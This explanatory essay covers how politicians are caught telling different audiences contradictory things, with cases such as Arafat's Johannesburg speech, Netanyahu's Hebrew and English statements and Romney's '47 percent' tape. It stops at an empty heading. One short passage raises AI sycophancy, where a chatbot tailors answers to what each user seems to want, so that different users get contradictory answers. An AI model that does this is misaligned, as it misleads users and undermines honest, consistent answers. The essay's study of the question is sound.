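# How politicians are caught saying different things to different audiences, and whether the same methods work on AI models

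## What counts as telling two audiences two things, and what catching it requires

Politicians speak to groups that want different things, and some tell one group what they would not tell another. Over roughly eighty years, broadcast monitors, journalists, rival campaigns, undercover recorders, fact-checkers and political ad archivists have each found ways to expose this, and researchers have recently begun testing AI models for something similar. All of this work depends on defining inconsistency, because most of the ways politicians vary their messages are consistent.

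Suppose a candidate promises farmers on Tuesday that she will keep the crop subsidy, then promises donors on Thursday that she will end it. This is an audience-dependent contradiction, in which one speaker makes statements to different audiences, at about the same time, that cannot both be her position.

Three similar cases don't count as telling two audiences two things. The first is an emphasis shift, where the politician talks to the farmers about the subsidy and to a meeting of parents about schools, and nothing in the schools speech contradicts her promise to the farmers. The second is a flip-flop, where she promises in March to keep the subsidy, changes her mind by August, and tells everyone so, including the farmers. Her position has changed over time, but it doesn't depend on the audience. The third is an ambiguous statement, where she tells both farmers and donors something like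 "I will get a fair deal for the people who feed this country and the people who pay for it." The farmers hear a promise of a subsidy and the donors hear a promise of a cut, but she has not contradicted herself.

A politician has told two audiences two things if she answers the same question at about the same time, but gives different audiences statements that contradict each other. The schools speech fails this test because it addresses a different question. The August announcement fails because it was not made at about the same time, and the vague sentence fails because it is a single statement that commits her to very little.

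Some real cases are harder to judge. Suppose a politician makes one promise to farmers in March and a conflicting one to donors in August. She can say she changed her mind in between, and nobody can disprove that from the two statements alone. If she repeats the March promise to the farmers in September, that defence no longer works. It can also be hard to tell whether two statements answer the same question. Pledges to protect farm incomes and to cut farm spending sound opposed, but she might be able to keep both by paying small farms more and large farms nothing.

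Omission is even harder to classify. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023), a review of research on tailoring political messages to their audiences, describes work by Grose and colleagues (2015) on representatives who disagree with a constituent about immigration. Such a representative can limit the damage by expressing understanding for the constituent's view and leaving out what he has done to advance his own. What he says need not be false or conflict with what he tells the other side. He passes the test above, though the constituent might feel misled on learning what he left out.

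Much famous campaigning is emphasis shift. According to Druckman, Ronald Reagan's team used private polls in 1980 to find positions that he shared with particular groups. It matched his economic positions to high earners, his social positions to born-again Christians and his foreign policy to the Republican base. On this account, a high earner and a born-again Christian could have compared what they had heard and found that Reagan also cared about other issues, but not that he had contradicted himself.

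### How speakers keep audiences apart

In 1959, the sociologist Erving Goffman named the basic mechanism "audience segregation". He treated everyday conduct as a performance, and the term describes a performer's effort to ensure that the people who see him in one role don't see him in another. Many of his examples are innocent, such as the priest who prefers to swim with people from outside his parish because the familiarity of the beach doesn't suit the respect he needs in church. An example closer to politics is the furniture clerk who runs down a cheaper suite to sell a customer a more expensive one, while a colleague across the showroom may be praising the same cheaper suite to a customer he is moving up from something cheaper still. Both sales depend on neither customer hearing the other's pitch. Goffman also thought that audiences often help to keep themselves separate, since taking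 a person at face value saves time and effort, so a farmer who likes what a politician told him has little reason to find out what the donors heard.

Joshua Meyrowitz, a media scholar, argued in 1985 that electronic media had merged many of these audiences. One of his examples, retold by the textbook site A First Look, is the civil rights leader Stokely Carmichael, who changed his language and mannerisms depending on whether the crowd in the hall was Black or white. Television put both crowds in front of him at once. On this description, Carmichael varied his style, so even this standard example of merged audiences is not a contradiction in the sense used here. Meyrowitz (1997), in *TV Politics*, applied the point to campaign promises. National politicians could once start from a common platform and add slightly different promises for each audience. With radio and television, a candidate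 who promises one thing in the Midwest and another in New York looks cynical to everyone watching, while a candidate who gives the same speech everywhere looks bland and ignorant of local concerns.

Social media merged audiences further. In *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (2011), Marwick and boyd described how platforms collapse several audiences into a single context, so that people can no longer manage them as they would face to face. Some Twitter users told them they concealed the subject of a post, much as a candidate uses a vague sentence. Meyrowitz saw the same pressure on politicians, who find it harder to be specific when everybody is listening. Merged audiences make contradictions easier to catch, but they also give a speaker reason to make her public statements vaguer or to save the specific ones for events without cameras.

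Speakers have a reason to keep audiences apart even when their messages agree, so the separation is not evidence that they are contradicting themselves. Druckman cites an experiment by Flores and Coppock (2018) in which the same political ads ran in Spanish and in English. The Spanish version raised support for the candidates among bilingual speakers and lowered it among people who spoke only English. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) found that appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians persuaded few members of those groups and also put off people outside them. A campaign that knew of these findings would want to control who saw its ads, even if it had nothing to hide about policy.

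Campaigns can also tailor a message without naming the group it is for. Tappin and colleagues (2023), also covered in Druckman's review, tested many messages on people with different profiles, then showed new participants the message that had done best for their profile. On two policy issues, this was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best message, but the advantage disappeared in a second setting with different ads and profiles. This kind of tailoring is harder to catch because the message need not show who it was meant for, so someone who came across it by accident would have no particular reason to look for other versions.

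### Four steps, and the chance of completing them

Whoever wants to expose the candidate with the two subsidy promises has to get through four steps, whatever the method.

1. Somebody records both statements, preferably word for word. This was not always possible even for presidents. Meyrowitz notes that at the start of the Eisenhower administration in the 1950s newspapers still had to paraphrase the president's answers to the press. A paraphrase leaves the speaker free to say that the reporter misunderstood.
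2. Somebody brings the two records together. Goffman wrote of "latent secrets", facts that would damage a performance but that nobody has yet collected into a usable form. Two speeches reported in two local newspapers can stay a latent secret for years, although neither was ever hidden.
3. Somebody judges whether the statements conflict. This is where the five-part test comes in, and where many promising pairs turn out to be emphasis shifts or changes of mind.
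4. Somebody publishes the result to people who care about it. The farmers have to hear of the dinner. Donors who had always taken the farm promise for campaign talk may not mind it at all, in which case telling only them achieves nothing.

A small sum shows how quickly the losses build up. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that someone records a rally 9 times in 10 and a private dinner 1 time in 10, and that when both recordings exist, someone compares them half the time. If these chances are independent of each other, the chance of detection is

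0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045,

or 4.5%. And this covers only the first two steps, so the chance of a sound, published finding is lower.

Better coverage of the rally hardly helps. If someone filmed every rally, the chance of detection would rise from 4.5% to 5%. Comparing every available pair instead would raise it to 9%. Doing both would raise it only to 10%, because nine dinners in ten leave no record to compare. But if nine dinners in ten were recorded and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to about 40%. The chance of detection can't exceed the recording rate for the least recorded audience. Collecting more footage of public events is easy, but it adds little because most of them are already recorded.

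This calculation assumes independence, which could make the estimate too low or too high. A guest who secretly records a dinner probably does so because she already knows the candidate's public line, and then the comparison is close to certain. Repetition also raises the chance of detection. If the candidate makes the same private promise at ten dinners, the chance that at least one recording exists is about 65%, and the chance of detection, for a single rally, is about 29%. But if the hosts of all ten dinners collect guests' phones at the door, the dinners are not ten separate chances, and the true figure could stay close to 4.5%.

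If 4.5% of contradictions come to light, about 22 would have occurred for each one exposed, so the absence of exposed contradictions would be weak evidence that a politician is consistent. The exposed cases also overrepresent speakers whose private events leak.

### Recording what speakers say, and asking them

Everything so far has assumed passive recording, in which the observer records what the speaker chose to say to a real audience. Its great strength is that the statements are genuine. The candidate made the promise to actual donors, who may have given her money because of it. Passive recording can also turn up things that nobody would have thought to ask about. Its weakness is that it often fails the second part of the test, which requires the same question. Farmers and donors raise different subjects, so an observer may collect a hundred hours of speech from both rooms without finding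 one issue on which the candidate took a position in each.

The alternative is to question the candidate under a chosen identity. One person writes to her as a farmer and asks whether she will keep the subsidy. Another, or the same person under another name, writes as a city donor and asks the same question. The questioner keeps the wording and the date the same, changes only who seems to be asking, and has both answers to compare. If the candidate replies, both recording chances and the chance of comparison in the sum rise close to 1.

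The drawback is that the audience is invented. The pair of letters shows what the candidate's office tells a stranger who claims to be a donor, but she may say something else to donors she has known for years. A junior member of staff may have written both replies, which raises the question of whether there was one speaker. The method also requires a lie, and it works only while the candidate believes it. Goffman observed that when an outsider walks in on a performance, the performers tend to switch to the show they would ordinarily stage for that outsider. A candidate who suspects the donor is a journalist will give the answer she keeps for journalists. Passive recording has the same problem whenever the speaker can see the camera, but a hidden recorder at a real dinner at least captures something the candidate meant for the people at the table.

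AI models raise the same question, because a chatbot answers each person separately and may show sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user believes or seems to want. A farmer and a donor who each ask a chatbot about the subsidy could get contradictory answers, and neither would ordinarily see the other's.

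## Comparing what leaders say at home and abroad, from 1939

A leader who addresses voters in one language and foreign governments in another can keep the two audiences apart without speaking in private. The speech to voters may be broadcast on national radio, where anyone can record it, but foreigners who don't know the language learn only what somebody translates for them. Recording the statements is therefore easier than comparing them, and contradictions go unnoticed because few people can follow both.

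### The monitoring services

Two wartime services monitored foreign broadcasts on a large scale. The BBC began on 26 August 1939, days before the Second World War broke out, and the United States set up what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) on 26 February 1941. Their purpose was to learn what other governments were telling their own people and everyone else, and catching leaders in contradictions was a by-product. FBIS moved to the CIA in 1946 and eventually ran about 20 monitoring stations around the world.

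Editors first chose which stations and programmes to follow, since no staff could listen to everything. Monitors who knew the language recorded and transcribed the broadcasts, then translated them into English, in full for important speakers and in summary for others. Analysts could compare the result with what the same government had said earlier or elsewhere, and the service sent bulletins to officials and journalists. The public could later buy many of the American translations through World News Connection, a Commerce Department service. It carried full texts from 130 countries, usually one to three days after the original.

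The editors' choice of what to follow limits every later step. If they skip a speech, foreign readers miss it, even if thousands of people at home heard it.

Both services survive in some form. BBC Monitoring left its country house at Caversham Park in 2018 and now works from the BBC's headquarters in London, with bureaus abroad, including in Jerusalem and Ramallah. FBIS became the Open Source Center in November 2005, and its successor, the Open Source Enterprise, is part of the CIA's digital directorate. Outsiders lost regular access to new American translations when World News Connection closed at the end of 2013.

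### Arafat in Johannesburg

On 10 May 1994, days after signing an agreement with Israel on Gaza and Jericho, Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), spoke in a mosque in Johannesburg. A South African journalist secretly recorded the closed-door address, according to the Center for Israel Education's *May 10, 1994*, and Israel Radio broadcast the tape a week later. In the radio's text, *Arafat's Speech in Johannesburg*, he said that "the Jihad will continue" and told his listeners they had to come "to fight and to start the Jihad to liberate Jerusalem". He also said he considered the agreement no more than the one the Prophet Muhammad had signed with the Quraysh, a 7th-century truce that soon broke down.

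Arafat gave the speech in English, and apologised at the start for how badly he spoke it. A closed room, rather than a difference in language, kept his audiences apart, and a monitoring service that followed only Arabic radio would have missed the speech. The case is more like the leaked recordings of later election campaigns than like those of leaders who say one thing in Arabic and another in English.

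In September 1993, Arafat had promised Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, that he would reject violence and terrorism. He explained himself at a news conference in Oslo on 18 May 1994, the day after the broadcast. JTA's *Arafat Says He Wants Jihad for Peace While Israelis Finish Gaza Withdrawal* quotes him as saying that he opposed violence and terror and would continue his "jihad for peace", by which he meant a peaceful crusade. Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, accepted the explanation. Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, who had not yet heard it, said he was hard-pressed to see how jihad could mean a struggle for peace.

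Arafat's two statements, made to different audiences eight days apart, probably contradict each other, but the words alone don't prove it. Whether they conflict depends on the word jihad, which in Arabic can mean either a struggle or a holy war. The Christian Science Monitor's *Palestinian Leader Attempts To Explain His Remarks* reported that none of Arafat's critics inside the PLO took his call literally. Much of the mosque speech was also about negotiation, including how he had held out for a letter from the Israelis that put Jerusalem on the agenda for talks. But "come and fight" is an odd phrase for a peaceful crusade, and he offered the peaceful reading only after the tape had come out, when he had good reason to.

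Arafat's comparison of the agreement to Muhammad's truce with the Quraysh is even harder to interpret. Some Israelis took it to mean that he planned to break the agreement when it suited him. He repeated it on 29 May to a meeting of Palestinian contractors, and this time he pointed out that the Quraysh had broken the truce, which would make Israel the side likely to break the agreement. By then he was no longer hiding the comparison.

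A single speech can't show that a politician habitually tells different audiences different things, so the Middle East Forum's *Two-Faced Yasir*, by Daniel Pipes and Alexander Stillman, compared 244 public statements that Arafat made between July 1994 and June 1995. They sorted speeches by where he gave them, press conferences by who attended and interviews by the language of the outlet, which gave 126 statements to Westerners (including Israelis) and 118 to Muslims. Arafat condemned violence against Israelis in just over half of the 38 statements to Westerners that mentioned it, and in none of the 13 statements to Muslims that did. After a suicide bombing at Netzarim in November 1994, he denounced the attack to an Israeli journalist but did not mention it in any of his nine statements to Arab audiences over the following week.

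A gap of about 20 in 38 against 0 in 13 is too large to put down to chance. But Pipes and Stillman were critics of Arafat, and they don't describe having a second reader check how they classified his words. Their findings also point more to omission than to contradiction. They found only about 20 statements on whether Israel was there to stay, and in those Arafat never denied it to Muslims. He shifted emphasis, talking to Muslims about honouring a signed agreement and keeping the warmer language about coexistence for the West. The strongest evidence against him is a smaller group of statements in which he called for jihad to continue, but these again depend on what he meant by "jihad".

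### Netanyahu in Hebrew and in English

In two Independence Day messages as Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu talked about barbecues, missile defence and the cost of living in Hebrew, and about restored sovereignty and a liberal democracy in English. A JTA post about the messages recalled that a younger Netanyahu used to warn audiences to pay attention to what Arafat said in Arabic. JTA saw nothing wrong with the difference, and the messages would also pass the test, since they covered different subjects.

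Benjamin Netanyahu's statements on a Palestinian state are a more plausible case of a leader saying different things at home and abroad. In a June 2009 speech at Bar-Ilan University, he said he would accept one if the United States guaranteed it would have no army and the Palestinians recognised Israel as the state of the Jewish people (The Christian Science Monitor, *Netanyahu says Israel ready for a Palestinian state*). At a press conference in Hebrew in July 2014, he ruled out full Palestinian sovereignty. Horovitz, in *Netanyahu finally speaks his mind*, complained that few outlets had reported the remark.

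On 16 March 2015, the day before an election, the Israeli website NRG asked Benjamin Netanyahu whether it was true that no Palestinian state would arise under his leadership. He answered "Indeed", according to JNS's *2 states, 1 opinion*. Three days later, having won, he told the American channel MSNBC that he wanted "a sustainable, peaceful two-state solution", but that circumstances would have to change first. The Embassy of Israel published the official text as *Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's Post-Election Interview on MSNBC*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Netanyahu revisits words on statehood* (2015) noted that he did not go on Israeli programmes to retract his NRG remark.

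Netanyahu told MSNBC that his policy had not changed and that he had never retracted the 2009 speech, so he gave up the obvious defence that he had changed his mind. The remaining defence is that both statements were true at once, because he wanted two states some day and saw no chance of them soon. His interview with NPR, the American public radio network, gives this defence some support. NPR put the NRG answer to him and asked whether a state was now possible in his coming term. In WGBH's *NPR's Interview With Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu* (2015), he replies that he doesn't think the conditions hold today. His English answer was therefore close to his Hebrew answer to the same question. Still, someone who heard only "Indeed" would have formed a very different idea of him from someone who heard only "two-state solution".

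Later that year, Netanyahu's party corrected one of his remarks only in Hebrew. Asked in Washington about unilateral steps to secure Israel's borders with the Palestinian territories, he had said in English that they were possible. After his coalition partners at home protested, his party's spokesman said in a Hebrew statement that Netanyahu had not meant withdrawal and would not uproot settlements. His office usually released such statements in both languages, but according to Jewish Journal's *In Hebrew, Netanyahu retracts comments on unilateral withdrawal* (2015), this one never appeared in English. The original remark was vague enough to fit the correction, so this too falls short of a contradiction.

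By 2025, Netanyahu's statements in English and Hebrew had largely converged. JNS's *Full text* (2025) shows that on 29 September, standing beside Donald Trump at the White House, he supported Trump's plan for Gaza and argued in English against recognising a Palestinian state. In a Hebrew video released the same day, he answered "Absolutely not" when a reporter asked whether he had agreed to a Palestinian state. The remaining difference was in what he left out. In November the UN Security Council endorsed the plan in a resolution that mentioned a possible "pathway" to statehood. OPB's *U.N. Security Council approves a U.S. plan for a Gaza stabilization force* (2025) reported that he had repeated his opposition to a state the day before the vote. Israel Hayom's *Netanyahu praises Trump after UN vote; mum on Palestinian state* (2025) reported that afterwards he praised Trump on X in English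 only and did not mention the pathway.

### Counting instead of picking

Anyone who searches the speeches of a long career will find some that conflict. To avoid picking out only such pairs, Friedman, Kampf and Balmas (2017), in *Exploring Message Targeting at Home and Abroad*, collected 644 messages from 412 public appearances by Israeli leaders in three periods. In each message, the speaker took a position on one of seven issues, such as borders, settlements or Jerusalem. The researchers coded the position as dovish (1), equivocal (2) or hawkish (3) and recorded whether the leader delivered the message in Israel or abroad. A second coder checked 105 of the messages and mostly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

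| Period | Hawkish, home / abroad | Equivocal, home / abroad | Dovish, home / abroad | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1973 | 100% / 96% | 0% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 0.04 |
| 1993–2000 | 61% / 30% | 11% / 41% | 28% / 28% | 0.31 |
| 2009–2012 | 73% / 61% | 14% / 8% | 13% / 32% | 0.28 |

The middle row covers the years of the Oslo peace talks. Leaders took a hawkish line twice as often at home as abroad, where their messages were vaguer but no more dovish. The gap was wider for governments of the left, with 60% of messages hawkish at home and 17% abroad. For the one government of the right, the figures were 67% and 50%.

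Friedman and colleagues found almost no gap in the earliest period, although Meyrowitz's argument about merged audiences would predict the widest gaps then, when news crossed borders slowly. They argue that leaders send different messages when they are negotiating, because they then have to look flexible to foreigners and tough to voters. The first two rows fit this explanation well. The third fits less well than Friedman and colleagues suggest, since there was hardly any negotiation in 2009–2012 and the average gap was nearly as wide as during Oslo. Most messages in that period were hawkish in both places, as they stress, but the share of dovish messages was more than twice as high abroad.

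The study sorted messages by place, not language, and it compares groups of statements, so a gap in the table need not mean that any one leader contradicted himself. In the study's own best example, Peres told Israel's parliament in 1993 that a right of return for Palestinian refugees would destroy the Jewish majority. In 1994 he told an international press conference that Israel had let over 100,000 refugees back to join close family, and that the rest would need some kind of solution. The second statement sounds much softer, but it doesn't contradict the first, because it doesn't promise a right of return.

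### A monitor with a point of view

Yigal Carmon, a former counter-terrorism adviser to the Israeli government, founded the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI) in 1998. MEMRI does for the Middle Eastern press roughly what FBIS did for radio, but it also promotes a cause. It translates articles, mostly from Arabic in its early years, and emails them free to journalists, politicians and academics.

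Brian Whitaker, a Guardian journalist who received MEMRI's emails, made the main complaint against the institute in *Selective Memri* (2002). He called its translations high-quality but objected to which articles it picked, and to the fact that several of the people who ran it had ties to Israeli military intelligence. Carmon replied that Whitaker seemed to think "holding up a mirror to the Arab world will reflect badly on them", according to Powerbase's *Yigal Carmon*, a profile on a wiki critical of him. Others also accused MEMRI of mistranslation. One of them withdrew that charge and apologised in CounterPunch's *A Note on MEMRI and Translations* (2003), but maintained that the institute chose extracts selectively and stripped them of context.

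Selection can mislead even if every translation is perfect. Suppose that a newspaper prints 200 columns a year and 10 of them call for violence. A monitor translates 8 of those 10 and 2 of the other 190. Its readers see a newspaper in which 80% of columns call for violence, when the true figure is 5%. (The numbers are invented.)

How much a monitor's bias matters depends on the claim. If a president told one audience that he would keep a treaty and another that he would tear it up, he contradicted himself, no matter who found the statements or why. A partisan monitor may even be the most likely to find them, because it has a motive to read everything. But it can't be trusted on how often the president does this, and readers of its extracts can't tell whether he took back the threat in the next sentence. Many extracts also come from columnists rather than leaders. A violent column in a state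 newspaper and a mild speech by the president come from different people, so they don't show that the president contradicted himself, though they may reveal something about the government.

### How translation makes and hides contradictions

The larger danger in this work is an honest mistake, because the judgement usually rests on a translation, and translators have to choose between possible meanings. Netanyahu's Hebrew video of September 2025 is a small example. Atlas News' *M007-ISRAEL DECLARACIONES NETANYAHU* (2025), which carries the Reuters script, has him say that "we would resist in force" a Palestinian state. AFP's version, as printed by LBCI, is "strongly oppose". Jago News used the more violent version in its headline, *Netanyahu insists Israel will 'forcibly resist' Palestinian statehood*. That version sounds like a military threat, while AFP's is a diplomatic position. Hebrew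 has an ordinary idiom for firm opposition, *lehitnaged be-tokef*, whose last word can also suggest force. If that is what he said, AFP was right, and anyone who compared "forcibly resist" with his milder English at the White House would have found a contradiction created by the translation.

In January 2024, some outlets reported that Netanyahu had said in Hebrew that Israel must control everything "from the river to the sea", which echoes a pro-Palestinian slogan. Snopes (2024) found that translations differed on whether he had used those words, although his meaning was not in doubt.

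Translation can hide a contradiction just as easily. If Arafat had spoken Arabic in Johannesburg, a translator could have rendered jihad as "struggle", leaving him nothing to explain in Oslo, or as "holy war", making the contradiction clear. Even his English speech exists in several versions. Israel Radio's text says that Jerusalem is not for the Palestinian people but for all Muslims. The Center for Online Judaic Studies' *May 10, 1994 Jihad* inserts "[only]" after "not", so that Jerusalem is for the Palestinians as well.

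Governments sometimes let the official text differ between languages. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China in the English version of their joint communiqué. The Chinese version used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises" and so suggests agreement. The Chinese text of a 1972 communiqué had used a weaker verb. American officials told the Senate that they regarded the English text as binding. Each government could therefore quote its own version accurately while giving its public a different idea of what Washington had conceded. This is closest to the vague promise that farmers and donors interpret differently, except that here neither audience can spot the vagueness without reading the other's version. It is hard to call this a contradiction, since Washington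 said openly which text it stood by.

Machine translation has removed much of the delay in comparing statements across languages, so leaders get much less protection from speaking in a language that foreigners don't know. By 2025 anyone with a phone could get a rough English version of a Hebrew or Arabic post in seconds, while subscribers to World News Connection had waited a day or more. A rival or reporter who speaks only English can now search years of a leader's statements at home for any that may conflict with what the leader said abroad. This eases the old limit on how much a staff of monitors could follow, but it doesn't reveal what leaders say in private.

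Machine translation helps less with judging whether two statements conflict than with finding them. Like a human translator, a program has to choose a meaning for a word such as *jihad* or *be-tokef*, but it usually produces one fluent sentence with no sign that there was a choice. Human monitors could at least add a note. An apparent conflict found through machine translation is therefore a reason to ask someone who knows the language to check the original words. The same applies when comparing an AI model's answers in two languages.

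## Leaked fundraiser remarks and open microphones, 2006 to 2026

Broadcast monitors could follow anything a leader said on air, but Arafat's mosque speech became public only because a journalist secretly recorded it. Private remarks usually get out in one of four ways: a guest or worker at the event records them, someone leaks a document describing them, hackers steal them from an email account, or an open microphone picks them up while the speaker believes nobody is listening. All four give access to private events, where an extra recording is worth far more than at a rally, as calculated earlier.

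### The "47 percent" recording

On 17 May 2012, Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for US president, spoke at a private home in Boca Raton, Florida, to donors who had paid $50,000 each. He told them that 47% of Americans would vote for Barack Obama no matter what, people "who are dependent upon government, who believe that they are victims". IVN's *Leaked Video Leaves Romney Campaign On Damage Control* (2012) quotes him adding that his job "is not to worry about those people".

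Scott Prouty, a bartender at the event, put his camera on the bar and filmed Romney. Accounts of his reasons differ. In Newsday's *Man behind Romney's 47% tape goes public*, Prouty says he brought the camera in case Romney posed for pictures with the staff. Memmott (2013), in *'47 Percent' Video Maker*, reported that Prouty went there meaning to record. Jonathan Alter, who interviewed him for a book, wrote in Washington Monthly that Prouty had put in a large memory card because he thought he might hear something different from what he saw on television. He may well have wanted both photographs and a recording.

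The recording took four months to become news. According to Alter, Prouty was most disturbed by Romney's story of touring a Chinese appliance factory where young women slept twelve to a room behind barbed wire. After hesitating for two weeks, he began posting short clips of that passage on YouTube under the name Anne Onymous. He darkened them so that nobody could trace them to the dinner, but this also removed the details a stranger would have needed to check them. Few people noticed the clips. David Corn of the magazine Mother Jones, who eventually broke the story, told Columbia Journalism Review that the missing details had made them harder to accept.

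Corn had been reporting on investments by Romney's old firm, Bain, with leads from James Carter IV, a grandson of former president Jimmy Carter. According to The New Republic's *How Mother Jones Got That Story*, Carter sent Corn the factory clip in late August and then tracked down Prouty, who had posted it. Memmott writes instead that Prouty approached Carter. Prouty agreed to mail the whole video, and Corn found the 47 percent passage only when he watched it.

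Mother Jones then had to verify the video. Corn worked out the date and the host from the complete recording, which tied it to a real event. The magazine's video staff looked for signs of doctoring (Folkenflik, 2012, *How 'Mother Jones' Got The Secret '47 Percent' Video*), and lawyers reviewed it. In return for the tape, Corn had promised to blur the picture and not to identify the event. He published on 17 September. Prouty soon released him from the promise, and two days later Corn (2012) posted the full tape, minus one to two minutes, so anyone could check whether the passage had been taken out of context. Romney had already responded on the evening of 17 September. He said he had put it inelegantly but did not deny saying it, which was stronger evidence that the video was genuine than any technical test.

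In undercover footage from the activist group Project Veritas, a Democratic operative later claimed that his colleagues had arranged the recording. Corn called this "100 percent false", according to The Washington Times (2016). If the claim were true, we would think differently of the people behind the tape, but Romney would still have said the same things.

### What the recording did to the polls

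Most of the polling evidence suggests that the tape did not cost Romney the election, though many people believe it did and he acknowledged that his words "did real damage".

Salon's *Study* (2012) compared two early polls. Gallup found that 36% of voters said the remarks made them less likely to support Romney and 20% said more likely. Among independents, the figures were 29% and 15%. A Vanderbilt University and YouGov project showed people the video and identified swing voters, a much smaller group than independents. Of these swing voters, 24% said the video made them less likely to support Romney and 20% said more likely. Among Democrats, 56% said less likely, but few of them were going to vote for Romney anyway. Such answers measure how people feel about a remark better than they measure lost votes.

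The best evidence that the video had an effect came from the forecaster Nate Silver. Mother Jones' *Nate Silver* (2012) reported that he put Obama's lead at 4.1 points on the day the video came out and 5.7 points later that month. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the video's effect from that of everything else that happened in between, and Mother Jones had an obvious interest in the result.

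The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck had better data because they could follow the same people over time. YouGov interviewed 45,000 people for them in December 2011, then reinterviewed 1,000 of them every week until the election. Sides and Vavreck concluded that the video had "at best a small and temporary effect". Good Authority's *The myth of Mitt Romney’s 47% comment won’t die* (2023) quotes polling averages in which Obama led by about 4 points both on the day of release and a week later. After two weeks his lead had shrunk by about a point.

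But the share of Republicans who were undecided rose from 4% to nearly 12% in those two weeks. After the first presidential debate it fell to just over 1%, as these voters returned to Romney. If Republicans were about a third of voters, a rise of 8 points among them is between 2% and 3% of the electorate. That is close to the 2% that Obama's deputy campaign manager, Stephanie Cutter, said had left Romney without moving to Obama.

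Even those small shifts may be partly an illusion. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2014) used about 750,000 interviews with 346,000 people from the same campaign, and concluded that polls swing even though few people change sides because supporters of a candidate who is having a bad week become less willing to take part. The tape could have mattered in some other way, for example by using up a week of Romney's campaign, but it probably didn't decide the election.

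### Eleven other leaks

The clearest case of a leader admitting that he had deceived the public comes from Hungary. In May 2006, a month after winning an election, Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány told a closed meeting of his Socialist members of parliament that they had lied morning, noon and night about the state of the country. Hungarian radio broadcast a recording of the speech on 17 September. Protesters stormed the state television building the next night, but Gyurcsány won a confidence vote in October and stayed in office until 2009. His defenders may be right that the speech was a plea to stop lying, but he had still told voters one thing and his own party another. He also couldn't claim to have changed his mind, since he said they had known at the time that what they told the public was untrue.

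The memo leaked during the 2008 US campaign is much weaker evidence. Obama was telling voters in Ohio that he would renegotiate NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. In February his economic adviser, Austan Goolsbee, met Canadian officials in Chicago. One of them wrote the memo, which leaked the day before the Ohio primary. According to the memo, Goolsbee told them to see the campaign's language as "more about political positioning than a clear articulation of policy plans". Goolsbee disputed the wording, and the Canadian embassy denied that he had described a private position different from the public one. The memo paraphrases an adviser, so it can't show that Obama contradicted himself.

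A month later, on 6 April, Obama told donors in San Francisco that people in struggling small towns get bitter and "cling to guns or religion". Mayhill Fowler, a supporter who also wrote for the Huffington Post, recorded and published the remark. It offended many of the voters he was describing, but it didn't contradict anything he had told them.

Open microphones catch shorter and stranger remarks. At a summit in Seoul on 26 March 2012, one picked up Obama telling Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, that he would have "more flexibility" on missile defence after his election. The remark suggests that he was keeping something from voters, but he didn't say what he would do with the flexibility. After the State of the Union address on 7 March 2024, a microphone caught President Joe Biden saying he had told Netanyahu they would have a "come to Jesus" meeting about aid to Gaza. He had just called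 for more aid in the speech. In November 2026, at a climate summit in Turkey, another caught Australia's Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, making a crude joke to a minister about carrying a phone in his pocket, according to ABP Live's *'Because Of Your D***?'* (2026).

Ted Cruz's case is harder to judge. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, Cruz, a Republican senator running for president, said the issue would be "front and center" in his campaign. At a Manhattan fundraiser that December, a donor who disagreed with him asked whether it was a top-three priority. Cruz said it was not, and that the states should decide. TheBlaze's *Politico Reports Leaked Audio ‘Could Mean Trouble’ for Ted Cruz* recounts a television discussion in which Mike Allen, who had broken the story for Politico, said Cruz had always wanted to leave the matter to the states.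 Allen expected rivals to accuse Cruz of stressing different priorities in different settings rather than of saying something different. That seems right about the policy, but making the issue "front and center" is hard to reconcile with leaving it out of his top three priorities, unless the first describes a campaign and the second a presidency.

During the 2016 campaign, hacking exposed two remarks Hillary Clinton had made in private. AP reported on a recording of a February fundraiser in Virginia, which hackers had taken from a staff member's email. In it she described young supporters of her rival Bernie Sanders as "living in their parents' basement" and called his political revolution a "false promise". Donald Trump told a rally that she was mocking Sanders's supporters, but she had been saying in public for months that her own plans were more realistic. The other remark came from a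 paid speech to a housing trade group in 2013, which WikiLeaks published in October 2016. Discussing how deals get made, Clinton said "you need both a public and a private position". People who thought her two-faced could use the line against her, although she later said she had been talking about Abraham Lincoln. She defended holding two positions, but didn't reveal a second position on any issue.

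Recordings of Trump's 2024 campaign fundraisers also leaked. Three reporters obtained them for a book, and CNN broadcast some of them in July 2025. Zee News' *‘I Told Putin I Would Flatten Moscow’* reports that he told donors he had once threatened to bomb Moscow if Russia invaded Ukraine, and that he would throw "any student that protests" out of the country. He said similar things to crowds, but less bluntly.

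The best documented recent leak concerns Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026. On 24 September he spoke to about a dozen people at a lunch in Washington. Asked whether "he" was a bit of a drag, apparently meaning Trump, Paxton answered that the party's recent convention "dropped our numbers". The New York Times obtained the audio from a guest who opposed him. Fox 4's *In leaked audio, Ken Paxton says Trump convention dropped Republican polling numbers* (2026) reports that several people confirmed to the newspaper that Paxton was there, two remembered the question and one remembered the answer. Reporters normally check with witnesses like this when they can't identify an event from the recording alone. The witnesses couldn't resolve everything, because parts of the audio were hard to make out, according to Truthout's *Ken Paxton Caught on Tape Saying Trump’s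 Midterm Convention Dragged Republicans Down*.

Paxton's adviser called the report "manipulated nonsense" and said the campaign's numbers had improved since early September. That sounds like the opposite of what Paxton said at the lunch, but the claim came from the adviser rather than Paxton, and the numbers might have dropped after the convention and then recovered. In a later clip, Paxton blamed the war with Iran and petrol prices for his troubles, and his campaign replied that he had said what every Texan already knew, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Rally for Flailing MAGA Candidate Hit by Embarrassing Leak* (2026).

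### How many were contradictions

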